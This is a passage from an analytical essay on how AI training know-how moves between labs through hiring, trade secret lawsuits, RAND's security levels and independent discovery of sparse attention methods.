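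Companies that hired from firms with a larger share of AI workers were slightly more productive. Doubling that share went with about a third of one per cent more sales from the same inputs. Wang and colleagues consider this substantial, since AI workers were only about 0.2% of all staff. Better-run companies might simply recruit from better places, so the researchers also used differences in how strictly American states enforce noncompete clauses, which affect hiring but should not otherwise affect a company's sales. They again found a positive effect.

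More surprisingly, the study found that the benefit came mainly from hiring people who had worked at "flat" organisations, those with few layers of management. But it measures flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of management levels, which it caps at twelve. A company with 120,000 employees and twelve levels scores 10,000, while a startup with 60 employees and three levels scores 20. The measure may therefore largely reflect the size of the source firm, so the finding is weak evidence that recruits from small, informal labs bring more with them.

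Even without that problem, a rise in sales at an ordinary company doesn't show that a training secret was transferred. A retailer may benefit from hiring somebody who can build a good recommendation system from published methods. The study supports the general idea that AI workers take their experience with them when they change jobs, as chip engineers did, but it can't show that Meta learned anything OpenAI wanted to hide.

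### What a researcher can take along

According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, the most sought-after researchers bring more than the contents of papers and code: they have judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other scientists. Researchers can take all of this to a new lab without taking any files.

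Knowing what failed can be almost as useful as knowing what worked. Suppose a lab has ten plausible ways to fix a training problem, only one of them works, and each takes two weeks to test. If the lab tries them in random order, it needs 5.5 tests on average, or 11 weeks. If a recruit remembers that six of the ten failed elsewhere, the lab has only four left to try and needs 2.5 tests on average, or five weeks, so it saves six weeks without being told which one works. The saving would be smaller in practice, because an idea that failed with one lab's data and software may succeed with another's.

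Researchers who change labs leave most of their team behind and, if they obey the law, the code, data and computing infrastructure too. The new lab has to rebuild a method within its own systems. This may be harder for someone from Google, which has its own AI chips, called TPUs, because most leading models elsewhere have been trained on Nvidia's. The general idea behind a training method should still work on different chips, but some of the engineering around it may not.

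Dozens of people may each know only part of a frontier method. Labs can partly solve this problem by hiring people who already work together, because such a group can divide the work as before and fill gaps in one another's memory. Meta hired the three colleagues from Zurich, OpenAI hired three people at once from Thinking Machines, and Google brought back Shazeer with part of the Character.AI team.

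A researcher's knowledge also goes out of date. DeepMind reportedly makes some researchers wait six to twelve months on full pay before joining a rival, so their knowledge of its experiments is up to a year old when they start.

The reasons people give for moving suggest that know-how goes mostly to companies that are already rich, which is a premise of the argument about secrecy. Besides pay, top researchers want computing power and a say in what their employer builds, according to Axios. Kahn and Goldman list pay and access to chips among the likely reasons why even well-funded startups lose people to the big labs. Universities and nonprofits can offer far less of either.

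### Meta's models before and after the hires

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many tests into a single score called the Intelligence Index. Maverick, the larger of the two Llama 4 models tested, scored 18 when Meta released them in April 2025. Muse Spark, the first model from the new division, scored 52 on 8 April 2026, just over nine months after Zuckerberg's memo. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked it behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

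Meta's models kept improving. Artificial Analysis changed the scale of its index during the year, so later scores can't be compared with the 52. On a common scale, Muse Spark 1.2 was 11 points ahead of the April model in August. On 2 September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61, or 62 in a version that only Meta's partners could use. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) placed the partners' version behind only Anthropic's Claude models. Meta released a more capable series, Muse Wonder, on 12 October, and Forlini (2026) judged in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that the company had caught up.

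One would expect this if experienced recruits bring valuable know-how. The jump from 18 to 52 exaggerates the gain, since Artificial Analysis tested Llama 4 as a model that answers without reasoning at length first, and most leading labs had reasoning models by 2026. Meta's rank is better evidence, because Meta overtook most of its rivals while they were improving too.

VibeCodeHQ's *Meta Ships Muse Spark, the First Model From Alexandr Wang's Superintelligence Lab* quotes Meta as saying that its new pretraining methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. If so, buying more chips can't fully explain Meta's progress. The recruits may have supplied some of the improvement, but Meta's engineers could also read a year's worth of new papers, including DeepSeek's account of how to train a reasoning model.

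Meta made other large changes while it was hiring from OpenAI. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) described the June 2025 reorganisation as a bet on money, talent and computing power together. Meta also put a new leader in charge of its AI staff and, in October 2025, cut more than 600 jobs in its AI division. Better management or a clearer plan might have produced much of the gain with the old staff. Singh and Agrawal could compare inventors who moved with similar inventors who stayed, but there is no similar company that spent as much as Meta and hired nobody from OpenAI.

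Chinese labs offer a rough comparison. Kahn and Goldman write that DeepSeek and Moonshot built competitive models although Chinese labs don't compete for the same researchers as American labs. A lab can therefore get close to the frontier without hiring from OpenAI. But Meta's Muse Spark scored above GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7, two of the strongest Chinese models, at its release. Meta's recruits, its larger budget or both may explain the difference.

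Thinking Machines had the opposite combination, with many people from OpenAI but much less computing power than the big labs. By January 2026 its only product was a tool for adapting other developers' open models. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had raised $1 billion and released no model. These cases make it unlikely that the recruits alone explain Meta's recovery. They don't prove that experienced people achieve little without money and chips, because neither company was necessarily trying to build a rival to ChatGPT within a year.

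In April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark did well on reasoning questions but was less impressive at agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself. It scored 1,427 on a test of realistic office work, against 1,676 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Meta acknowledged that it was behind in coding and long tasks. That pattern would make sense if the recruits who left OpenAI in mid-2025 brought a good knowledge of its reasoning methods but had missed its later work on agents, though Meta may simply have worked on reasoning first.

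By September 2026, the partners' version of Muse Spark 1.3 had the best score of any model on one test of agentic work in banking. Anything the researchers Meta recruited from OpenAI in June 2025 remembered about OpenAI's experiments was by then more than a year old. Their skill may well have contributed to Meta's later progress, but OpenAI's secrets from 2025 are a less likely cause.

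## xAI v. OpenAI: what the law lets a researcher take to a rival

Outsiders can only guess what Meta's recruits told their new colleagues, but a court can order a company to hand over its internal messages and code. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had obtained xAI's secrets by recruiting its staff. The judge dismissed the case without deciding whether OpenAI had obtained any secrets, but her reasons explain how much a company may learn from a rival's staff without breaking the law.

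### xAI's two lawsuits

xAI says that eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. In Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a lawyer who followed the dispute describes the lawsuits that came after. xAI first sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account. On 2 September xAI obtained a temporary restraining order that barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer held its confidential information. OpenAI withdrew its offer, and Li never worked there.

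According to Li's court filings, the FBI searched his home, car and hotel room as part of a criminal investigation the day before xAI sued him. Li has denied wrongdoing, and he declined to answer many of xAI's questions about where its data had gone, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

Later in September xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of recruiting Li and others to get Grok's source code, business plans and methods for building data centres. A second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code to a personal device before joining OpenAI. xAI said that Li and Fraiture had both dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had downloaded xAI material while negotiating their job offers.

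OpenAI replied that none of this described its own conduct. According to xAI, the recruiter had sent Li a link to cloud storage the day before he uploaded the code. OpenAI answered in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that the link led to paperwork about pay and benefits, and that even xAI said the code went to Li's own account. xAI also said in its complaint that Fraiture had deleted the code while on garden leave, when a departing employee is still paid but does not work.

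Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026 but gave xAI three weeks to amend it. xAI asked her to pause the case for six months while it looked for evidence. She refused, saying that plaintiffs must investigate before they sue. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* describes how xAI's case then narrowed to a single presentation, which Li allegedly gave to OpenAI's engineers while the company was recruiting him. In it, he allegedly disclosed the reinforcement learning and post-training methods behind Grok 4. OpenAI had already told the court that the presentation never took place.

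On 15 June Lin dismissed this version too, "with prejudice", which means xAI cannot file the claim again. OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of its legal fees. To win the fees, OpenAI must show that the claim had no reasonable basis and that xAI brought it in bad faith. Courts rarely award fees on this ground. The federal appeals court that covers California has reversed one such award, because even a meritless claim doesn't prove an improper motive.

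### What counts as taking a secret

xAI sued under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law of 2016. A company that sues under it must first show that it has a trade secret and took reasonable steps to protect it. Among its secrets xAI listed Grok's code, its training and fine-tuning processes, and even the cabling and cooling of its data centres. As protective steps it listed confidentiality agreements, limits on who could see the code, and monitoring for unusual downloads.

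Beck Reed Riden thinks a frontier developer's private training methods easily qualify as trade secrets. But the company must describe each secret precisely enough for the other side to respond. A file is easier to describe that precisely than an engineer's sense of when a training run is going wrong, so much of the tacit knowledge in AI probably falls outside the Act.

The company must then show misappropriation, which can take any of three forms.

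- *Acquisition* means getting the secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or persuading someone to break a duty of confidence. The person who gets it must know, or have reason to know, that the means were improper.
- *Disclosure* means passing the secret on without the owner's consent.
- *Use* means putting the secret to work without the owner's consent.

A rival does not break trade secret law by taking apart a product it has bought, and discovering the same method independently is a complete defence.

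An employer can be liable for its own acts, for persuading someone else to steal, or for what its employees do in the course of their work. Li had never been an OpenAI employee, so the third ground did not apply. The restraining order had therefore hurt xAI's larger case, because keeping Li out of OpenAI also meant that xAI could not argue that OpenAI used what he knew.

### Why hearing a secret in an interview was not enough

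xAI's final complaint had two weaknesses. One concerned what OpenAI knew. xAI's main evidence was that one of Li's slides had allegedly carried the word "confidential". For this to prove that OpenAI knew it was hearing a trade secret, Li must have shown the slide or read out the label. The engineers must have taken the word to refer to xAI's information, and not to Li's promise to keep the recruitment talks private. They must also have recognised the material as a trade secret, when it might have been merely sensitive. Lin found an innocent explanation at each step, and xAI offered no facts to exclude any of them.

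Even if OpenAI's engineers had understood all this, xAI's claim would still have had another weakness, because xAI alleged only that they received what Li chose to present. Lin held that a company acquires a secret only by doing something to get it. Her reasoning follows an earlier California case, *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel*, in which the court held that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation. A company is not liable merely for listening to a candidate who volunteers an employer's secrets, though it could become liable by knowingly using them, and the candidate may be liable for disclosing them.

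xAI also could not show that OpenAI had gotten Li to reveal the secrets. Lin wrote that interviewers routinely ask candidates about their past work, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). If such questions were enough to suggest a plot, employers would risk a lawsuit whenever they asked them.

Job interviews can spread know-how between labs even when nobody changes jobs, which matters for the argument about secrecy. A lab could interview five researchers from a rival, hire none of them, and still learn which problems the rival considers important and perhaps which approaches it has given up. Counts of staff moves don't include what labs learn this way.

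### Noncompete clauses in California and Britain

Lin's rulings fit a long Californian tradition of letting people take their experience to a competitor. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids nearly all employee noncompete clauses. Since January 2024, employees have been able to sue over such clauses, including those signed in other states, and employers have had to tell staff that the clauses are void.

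Elsewhere in the United States, an employer can sometimes get a similar result through the doctrine of *inevitable disclosure*. The employer argues that a former employee's new job is so like the old one that they are bound to use the employer's secrets, and asks the court to act before they do. California courts reject this argument because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a noncompete agreement.

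In *Hooked Media Group v. Apple* (2020), a California court applied the same principle to what employees remember and ruled for Apple, the defendant. It held that a company may hire people who still know things about a competitor's business, provided it does nothing else wrong. If a former employer could sue people for using their own knowledge in a new job, it would in effect be imposing a noncompete clause on them after they had left.

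The principle clearly protects researchers who use general skill at a rival, such as knowing how to diagnose a failing training run. It gives them less protection if they use specific secrets. An engineer who remembers a former employer's exact recipe for filtering data may break the law by passing it on, even without having copied a file. Researchers and their new employers often can't tell general skill from a specific secret. Since the company that sues has to prove its case, this doubt tends to favour the people who move.

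Federal courts received a record 1,552 new trade secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than the year before, and California had the busiest district. Companies may not be more likely to sue over trade secrets where they can't enforce noncompete clauses. The one study of this question that Beck Reed Riden knows of, by Giri, Dang and McKiernan, found that the apparent link between a ban on those clauses and the number of cases fades after allowing for the state's population.

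British courts can enforce a noncompete clause if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's business. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, can therefore impose its reported noncompete periods of six to twelve months, which a lab in California could not do.

In the invented example from the beginning, hiring takes nine months and independent discovery takes twelve. A six-month noncompete clause would delay the recruit's arrival to month 15, and a twelve-month clause would delay it to month 21. Either way, the rival finds the method by itself in month 12, so the developer gains only three months. If independent discovery took 36 months, the developer would gain the full six or twelve. Noncompete clauses are therefore most useful for methods that are hard to rediscover. Even then, a rival can avoid the wait by hiring somebody who knows the same method and works in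 California.

### Apple's case against OpenAI

On 10 July 2026, less than a month after xAI's defeat, Apple sued OpenAI in the same federal district. The case concerns consumer hardware, so it provides no direct evidence about how OpenAI trains its models. But Apple alleges the kind of active conduct that xAI could not allege.

Apple's main targets are Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who joined OpenAI in January 2026, and Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple alleges that Liu kept a company laptop after leaving, used a flaw in the login system to reach Apple's network folders, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI.

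Apple also alleges that Tan used Apple's internal code names to ask job candidates about unreleased products and told them to bring actual parts to their interviews. According to the complaint, Tan and his colleagues gave recruits an internal Apple document about the security checks on departing staff. Apple cites this as evidence that OpenAI knew what those staff had promised to keep secret, which xAI had failed to show. To show that its trade secrets were used, Apple alleges that OpenAI or io Products, the hardware company it merged with, got an Apple supplier to perform a secret metal-finishing technique by pretending that Apple had agreed.

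OpenAI denies the allegations and says Apple is presenting ordinary job interviews as theft to stop people leaving. In August, Apple said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, so even if all these claims are true, they concern only a few per cent of the people who moved.

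Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reports that Judge Edward Davila said in October he was "highly likely" to bar the former employees from using Apple's information. The next day the two sides signed an agreement that made such an order unnecessary. According to the Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026), OpenAI and the other defendants promised not to access or use Apple's confidential information, to preserve evidence, and to let Apple's expert inspect copies of the devices and accounts that hold that information. They admitted nothing, and Davila has not ruled on whether anyone took a trade secret.

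OpenAI, in turn, told the court that an employee who had come from Apple and later returned there had sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts. Apple said it had found no evidence of this. On 27 November OpenAI countersued, alleging that Apple sets up departing employees to be accused of theft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*.

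### How anyone could prove that a model used a stolen method

If Lin had let xAI's case go ahead, xAI would eventually have had to show that OpenAI used its secrets. In most industries, outsiders can see signs of use. For example, a salesperson leaves with a customer list, and the new employer starts calling the customers. In one software case, the defendant's program had the same odd bugs as the plaintiff's, which was very unlikely unless somebody had copied the code.

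A language model shows few such signs. If OpenAI's next model reasoned better, the improvement could come from xAI's methods, OpenAI's own research, a published paper or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Beck Reed Riden adds that developers admit they don't fully understand how their models work, so it may be impossible to trace an ability to a particular stolen file.

That last difficulty is probably smaller than it looks. An expert could use OpenAI's records to find out whether it used a training method, without needing to understand the finished model. OpenAI would have the training code, the settings of each run, the results of its experiments and engineers' messages about them. If xAI's code were among OpenAI's files, an expert could find it by comparing the text.

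The main obstacle is getting access to those records. A company can usually demand them only after its complaint survives a motion to dismiss, but to survive, the complaint must already contain facts that point to acquisition or use. xAI faced this problem, and Lin did not relax the rule for it. The rule also protects OpenAI, because without it any lab could search a competitor's files just by suing.

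*WeRide v. Kun Huang*, a 2019 case about self-driving cars, shows one way to deal with the problem. WeRide accused its former chief executive of founding a competitor, AllRide, with copied code. WeRide's expert told the court that nobody could have independently developed the driving abilities AllRide demonstrated ten weeks after a former employee left WeRide. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did but most competitors did not. The expert said the code would be useful only with the radar there. The court found the evidence strong enough to issue an order against AllRide before trial.

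An AI lab could make the same argument if a rival mastered a difficult method suspiciously fast. But the lab would need to show how long the rival would have taken without help, which hardly anyone in AI can estimate. In the invented example, hiring saves the rival only three months, and no expert could reliably detect that from outside. The argument would work better for a method that takes years to rediscover, and a rival also gains the most by hiring people who know that kind of secret.

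Even with complete access to a rival's records, a lab would miss some of what its former employees brought there. If a recruit remembers which fixes failed, and the rival therefore skips six out of ten experiments, its records will show only the four it ran.

Experts can disagree even about whether one person used a single file. Apple's expert concluded that Liu had used one of the company's secret files in March 2026. The defendants' expert reported no evidence that Liu had used such a file with any AI platform, which leaves open whether he used it otherwise. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) notes that Davila declined to weigh the competing findings at that stage.

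### Why the courts are a poor guide to leaks

A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Lin therefore did not have to decide whether Li gave the presentation, what his slides contained, or whether OpenAI's engineers learned anything from them. Her ruling is not evidence that xAI's secrets stayed at xAI. The lawsuit does not show that they leaked either, since xAI had good reason to discourage its staff from leaving for OpenAI.

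Lawsuits also give a distorted picture of how secrets move between labs. Copying a file leaves a record, so xAI could describe uploads and downloads in detail. It could offer little more than one word on one slide as evidence of what Li said to OpenAI's engineers. If most know-how moves through conversation and memory, as people in the industry believe, most of it will never appear in a complaint.

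The same law may well restrain researchers who move to universities or nonprofits more than those who join rival labs. A researcher can use a secret method privately at another frontier lab, where the former employer will struggle to detect it. Researchers who move to a university or nonprofit will usually want to publish. Publishing a trade secret counts as disclosure, and the former employer can find it by reading the paper. These researchers may also have signed separate confidentiality terms. A cautious academic would keep quiet even about what is probably just general skill, because a university has little to gain from going to court over whether something is a trade secret, while a frontier lab has the lawyers to do so.

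## RAND's security levels: what it would take to stop the leaks

The law does little to stop researchers who change labs from using what they remember, so a developer that wants to keep a training method secret has to rely mostly on its own security. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in California, has studied how much security that would take. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels of protection and what each would demand of a lab's staff. It takes no position on which methods a lab should protect or how strongly.

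### What makes an insight easy to lose

RAND calls these secrets *algorithmic insights*, meaning new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system. The term covers ways to train a model, improve it after training and run it more cheaply. It excludes finished weights, raw data and anything already public.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a lab that got hold of a year's worth of improvements could train an equally good model with about a third of the compute.

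Six properties affect how easily an insight escapes and how much it is worth to whoever gets it.

- *Size*: how much information it contains.
- *Access*: how many people need it for their work.
- *Medium*: whether it exists as code, documents, slides or only in people's heads.
- *Observability*: whether outsiders can infer it from the product. They can easily notice that a model reasons before it answers, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace.
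- *Transferability*: how well it works on other models and other chips.
- *Shelf life*: how long it stays useful, which depends partly on how soon somebody else discovers it independently.

A tuning trick may take only a few sentences to explain, so an engineer can remember it and pass it on in conversation. A training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code is too long to memorize, so an engineer who wants to take one to a rival must either copy files, which leaves a record, or help to rebuild it. Rebuilding it may still be much faster than building the original, because the main design choices could fit on a page.

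The most valuable insights can be small. The transformer's attention mechanism, for example, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, counts the loss of one kilobyte (about 170 words) of a lab's most useful recent information as a serious breach. Stealing a frontier model's weights would require moving about two terabytes.

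### How the experts rated the routes

RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten more contributed separately. They judged which routes an attacker could feasibly use and how well various defences would work. RAND also interviewed eight experts in more depth. It ended up with 44 routes by which a lab could lose an insight, 38 of which it had already identified in an earlier study of how to protect weights. The six new ones include former employees, people reading over a researcher's shoulder, and *elicitation*, in which someone steers a friendly conversation towards a secret.

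The experts were most worried about people. Researchers may unknowingly reveal secrets in casual conversation or at conferences, which firewalls can't prevent.

These judgements are about what could happen and don't show which routes secrets have actually taken. The panel consisted mostly of security specialists, with only one participant listed as an expert in AI research and one in AI safety, so it was better placed to judge how secrets escape than how much secrecy harms research.

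### The five levels

Each level adds to the one below it and should stop a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Main changes for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Few beyond ordinary company security |
| 2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and $10,000 | Teams share sensitive results only with people who need them |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with codenames, monitoring for unusual behaviour, no personal devices |
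| 4 | A state operation with 100 people, a year and $10 million | Prior approval for foreign travel, review of publications, searches on leaving secure areas, remote work only from approved offices |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion | No remote work on protected insights, security clearances, tighter limits on travel, possibly housing on site |

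The main defence is *compartmentalisation*, which means dividing the lab's secrets into parts and showing each person only the parts they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how the efficiency of a new training recipe depends on that data. At a lab with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the head of the recipe team sends a summary instead. At level 3, the summary passes through a monitored channel, and at level 4, two people must approve it and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, and the summary arrives on a storage device while two people watch.

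OpenAI already does some of this. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that the company used "tenting" for projects such as its o1 model, keeping code, data and even conversations from people outside the project. This made it harder for teams to work together. One person said "you either had everything or nothing", though OpenAI later began to give people access to the particular parts they needed.

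Many labs have probably reached the first two levels, and security-conscious defence contractors already work under rules like those of level 3. Levels 4 and 5 could take years to prepare and might need government help. The experts mostly agreed that the upper levels would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense.

### Staff who leave for a competitor

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list a better job at a competitor among the reasons former employees might share what they know. Some may not realise that what they remember is a company secret. The experts thought even the weakest attackers could exploit this route.

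The remedies include confidentiality agreements, screening when people leave, and clear warnings about the consequences of sharing secrets. From level 2, the lab also cuts off departing employees' access, recovers its devices and asks them to confirm that they have returned or deleted any data. These measures protect files better than they protect what people remember. RAND's example of a former employee also involves files. American prosecutors accused a man of uploading a technology company's information before he left to start his own company.

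Compartments do more to stop leaks, because researchers can't take a rival secrets they never saw. At level 4, compartments should limit a planted spy to one part of the lab's secrets, and they would limit an honest engineer who leaves for a better job in the same way. At level 5, someone who changes compartments may first have to go through a cooling-off period. A Californian lab could require that wait of a researcher moving between its own teams, but not of one leaving for a rival.

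### Aschenbrenner's case for a lockdown

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the labs were leaking badly. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and that anyone who knew them could get a $100 million offer from a Chinese lab. Friends had told him that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone on Google's Gemini paper to recruit them. He joked that the labs' advances reached Chinese researchers but not American ones.

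Aschenbrenner concluded that the labs should lock up their secrets. He estimated that only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough, so the lab could vet and watch them closely. He took some hope from trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an hour's conversation could destroy their advantage. But trading firms outside California can often enforce noncompete clauses, which most American AI labs cannot, so these clauses may explain part of the firms' success. To protect secrets from nation-states, he wanted "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", which would restrict hiring directly and require more than an ordinary employment contract.

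A lab that adopted strict security alone might fall behind its competitors, so he wanted all American labs to adopt it together. Even if security slowed research by 10%, he argued, the country would be better off keeping 90% of its progress as a lead than losing its whole lead to theft. This comparison assumes that foreign labs would get almost everything without strict security and little with it. The argument is much weaker if they can discover the methods themselves.

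Aschenbrenner also argued on safety grounds that a lab with a lead of one or two years could spend an extra six months making sure a dangerous system was under control, while a lab with a lead of one or two months could not. That is a serious reason to accept secrecy, but it holds only if the leading lab uses the time for safety rather than to get further ahead.

### How much longer rivals would wait

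Dean guessed that about 1,000 people at a leading American lab had broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. In the forecast, that number rises at first, then falls to 200 and later to about 100 as the lab isolates its teams and automates research.

The table shows what such cuts could achieve if 2% of the people who know a whole method join one particular rival each year and the first to arrive brings the method along. It also assumes that the rival would otherwise discover the method independently in month 12, as in the invented example at the beginning. The last row takes "dozens" to mean 24 people.

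| People who know the method | Average months until one joins the rival | Average months until the rival has the method by either route |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 6 | 5.2 |
| 24 | 25 | 9.5 |

Dividing the method also helps. If the lab splits 100 people equally between two compartments and the rival needs one person from each, the rival waits an average of 18 months to get both. Independent discovery shortens the average wait to about ten months.

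The premise that leaks are hard to stop is therefore reasonable for a lab where a thousand people can see everything, and much weaker for one with strict compartments. But even the strictest compartments can't delay this rival beyond month 12.

Real compartments also leak. The Manhattan Project used them extensively while building the first atomic bombs, but according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the elaborate security culture at its Los Alamos laboratory caught none of the Soviet spies there. An AI company that wants a competitor's recipe has far fewer means than the Soviet Union had, so compartments may work better against a commercial rival.

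### The cost to outsiders and to a lab's own safety staff

The same measures could also keep know-how from outside researchers for longer. Level 4 requires a review of papers and blog posts that might touch on sensitive work. Level 5 restricts the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country and rules out routine sharing with foreign governments. In the example, cutting the group from 100 people to 24 delays the rival by another 4.3 months. If the stricter rules also delayed publication by six months, they would delay outsiders more than the rival.

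Wartime patents give some evidence that secrecy can slow research. During the Second World War, the American patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. Gross (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that the orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but that they also held back later inventions that would have built on it. Gross studied inventions in general, so the result doesn't show whether safety work would suffer more than other research.

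A lab's own safety researchers could lose more access than outsiders, because they can now see at least some of its secrets. If one of them suspected that a step in training teaches the model to deceive people, a summary like the one Dr. Chen received might omit the detail that matters, and its author would belong to the team under scrutiny. The problem is worse at level 5, where nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once, so a fault that arises from combining two methods could go unnoticed. Kokotajlo warned of this kind of isolation in his essay for the AI Futures Project.

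Something similar happened at Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. Managers told workers only what they needed to know, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *Community and Historical Society Discuss Sixth Episode of WGN’s Manhattan* adds that the workers knew little about uranium's dangers. Enough uranium-235 in one place can start a chain reaction. Los Alamos sent the physicist Richard Feynman to explain how to make the plant safe. Chemjobber (2013), in *Process Wednesday*, quotes Feynman's account of what Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, told him to do. He was to make sure that certain technically able people attended the meeting and, if they did not, to warn that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety.

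At Oak Ridge, compartments hid a danger from the people exposed to it, but the project made an exception without giving up secrecy altogether. An AI lab could likewise give safety researchers access to every compartment they need to inspect, at least below level 5.

Each exception makes a leak slightly more likely. If the lab in the example admits 20 safety researchers to a group of 100, and they leave for the rival as often as everyone else, the rival's average wait falls from 5.2 months to 4.5. If it admits them to a group of 24, the wait falls from 9.5 months to 8.0. Either loss of lead time seems small in return for having somebody check the work. But the loss is more than twice as large in the smaller group, so the labs that guard their secrets most closely would have the strongest reason to keep their safety staff out.

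## Two similar attention methods in one week: independent discovery as another explanation

On 18 February 2025, two Chinese AI companies released papers describing much the same idea. DeepSeek called its method Native Sparse Attention (NSA), and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, called its method Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA). Both methods reduce the computation a language model needs to handle long texts by applying attention to selected parts of the text instead of all of it. Both companies' founders were among the authors, according to TMTPOST's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Unveil New Attention Mechanisms* (2025).

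A coincidence like this could come from a leak. But each company could also have worked the method out alone.

### Why long texts are expensive

In *attention*, a model computes three lists of numbers for every token in a text: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, it multiplies that token's query by the key of every earlier token to get relevance scores. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to average the values. The weight on earlier token i is proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d), where q is the query, kᵢ is token i's key and d is how many numbers each contains.

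A text of n tokens therefore needs about n²/2 comparisons, so doubling the length quadruples the work. A thousand tokens need about 500,000 comparisons, and a million need about 500 billion. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, estimate that attention accounts for 70–80% of the time a model takes to generate text with a 64,000-token context.

Much of the computation spent comparing tokens adds little. In one study that Yuan and colleagues cite, the top fifth of tokens received about 70% of the total weight. *Sparse attention* saves computation by skipping most comparisons, but choosing which ones to skip must itself take little computation.

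### How the two methods choose what to read

NSA combines three ways of reading the earlier text. First, a small learned network condenses each stretch of 32 tokens into one summary, with a new stretch starting every 16 tokens, and the model attends to all the summaries. Second, the model reads 16 blocks of 64 tokens in full, nearly all of them chosen using the summaries' relevance scores. Third, it reads the latest 512 tokens. Another learned component sets the weight of each result. With 65,536 tokens of earlier text, the model reads about 4,096 summaries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones, for a total of 5,632 items, 11.6 times fewer than ordinary attention would need.

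*MoBA* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method. The model divides the text into equal blocks and averages the keys in each. It then multiplies the current token's query by each average and reads the few highest-scoring blocks in full, always including the block that contains the current token. In the largest test, it read 12 blocks of 4,096 tokens, or about 49,000 out of a million.

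| | NSA | MoBA |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in a block | 64 | 512 to 4,096 |
| Blocks read in full | 16 | 3 to 12 |
| How the model ranks blocks | Attention to learned summaries | Average of each block's keys |
| What else it reads | All the summaries and the last 512 tokens | Nothing |
| Adds parameters to the model | Yes | No |
| Largest model tested | 27 billion parameters, trained from scratch | 8 billion parameters, adapted from Meta's Llama 3.1 |

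Both methods performed about as well as full attention in tests. DeepSeek's model averaged 0.456 on nine general benchmarks, against 0.443 for a matching model with full attention. Moonshot's adapted Llama model scored 0.7818 on a long-text benchmark, against 0.7849 with full attention, and its attention layers processed a million tokens up to 6.5 times faster. But Moonshot's method, MoBA, replaced less of the original design than DeepSeek's did, because the Llama model kept full attention in its last three layers and used it in every layer when generating answers.

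### Whether one company copied the other

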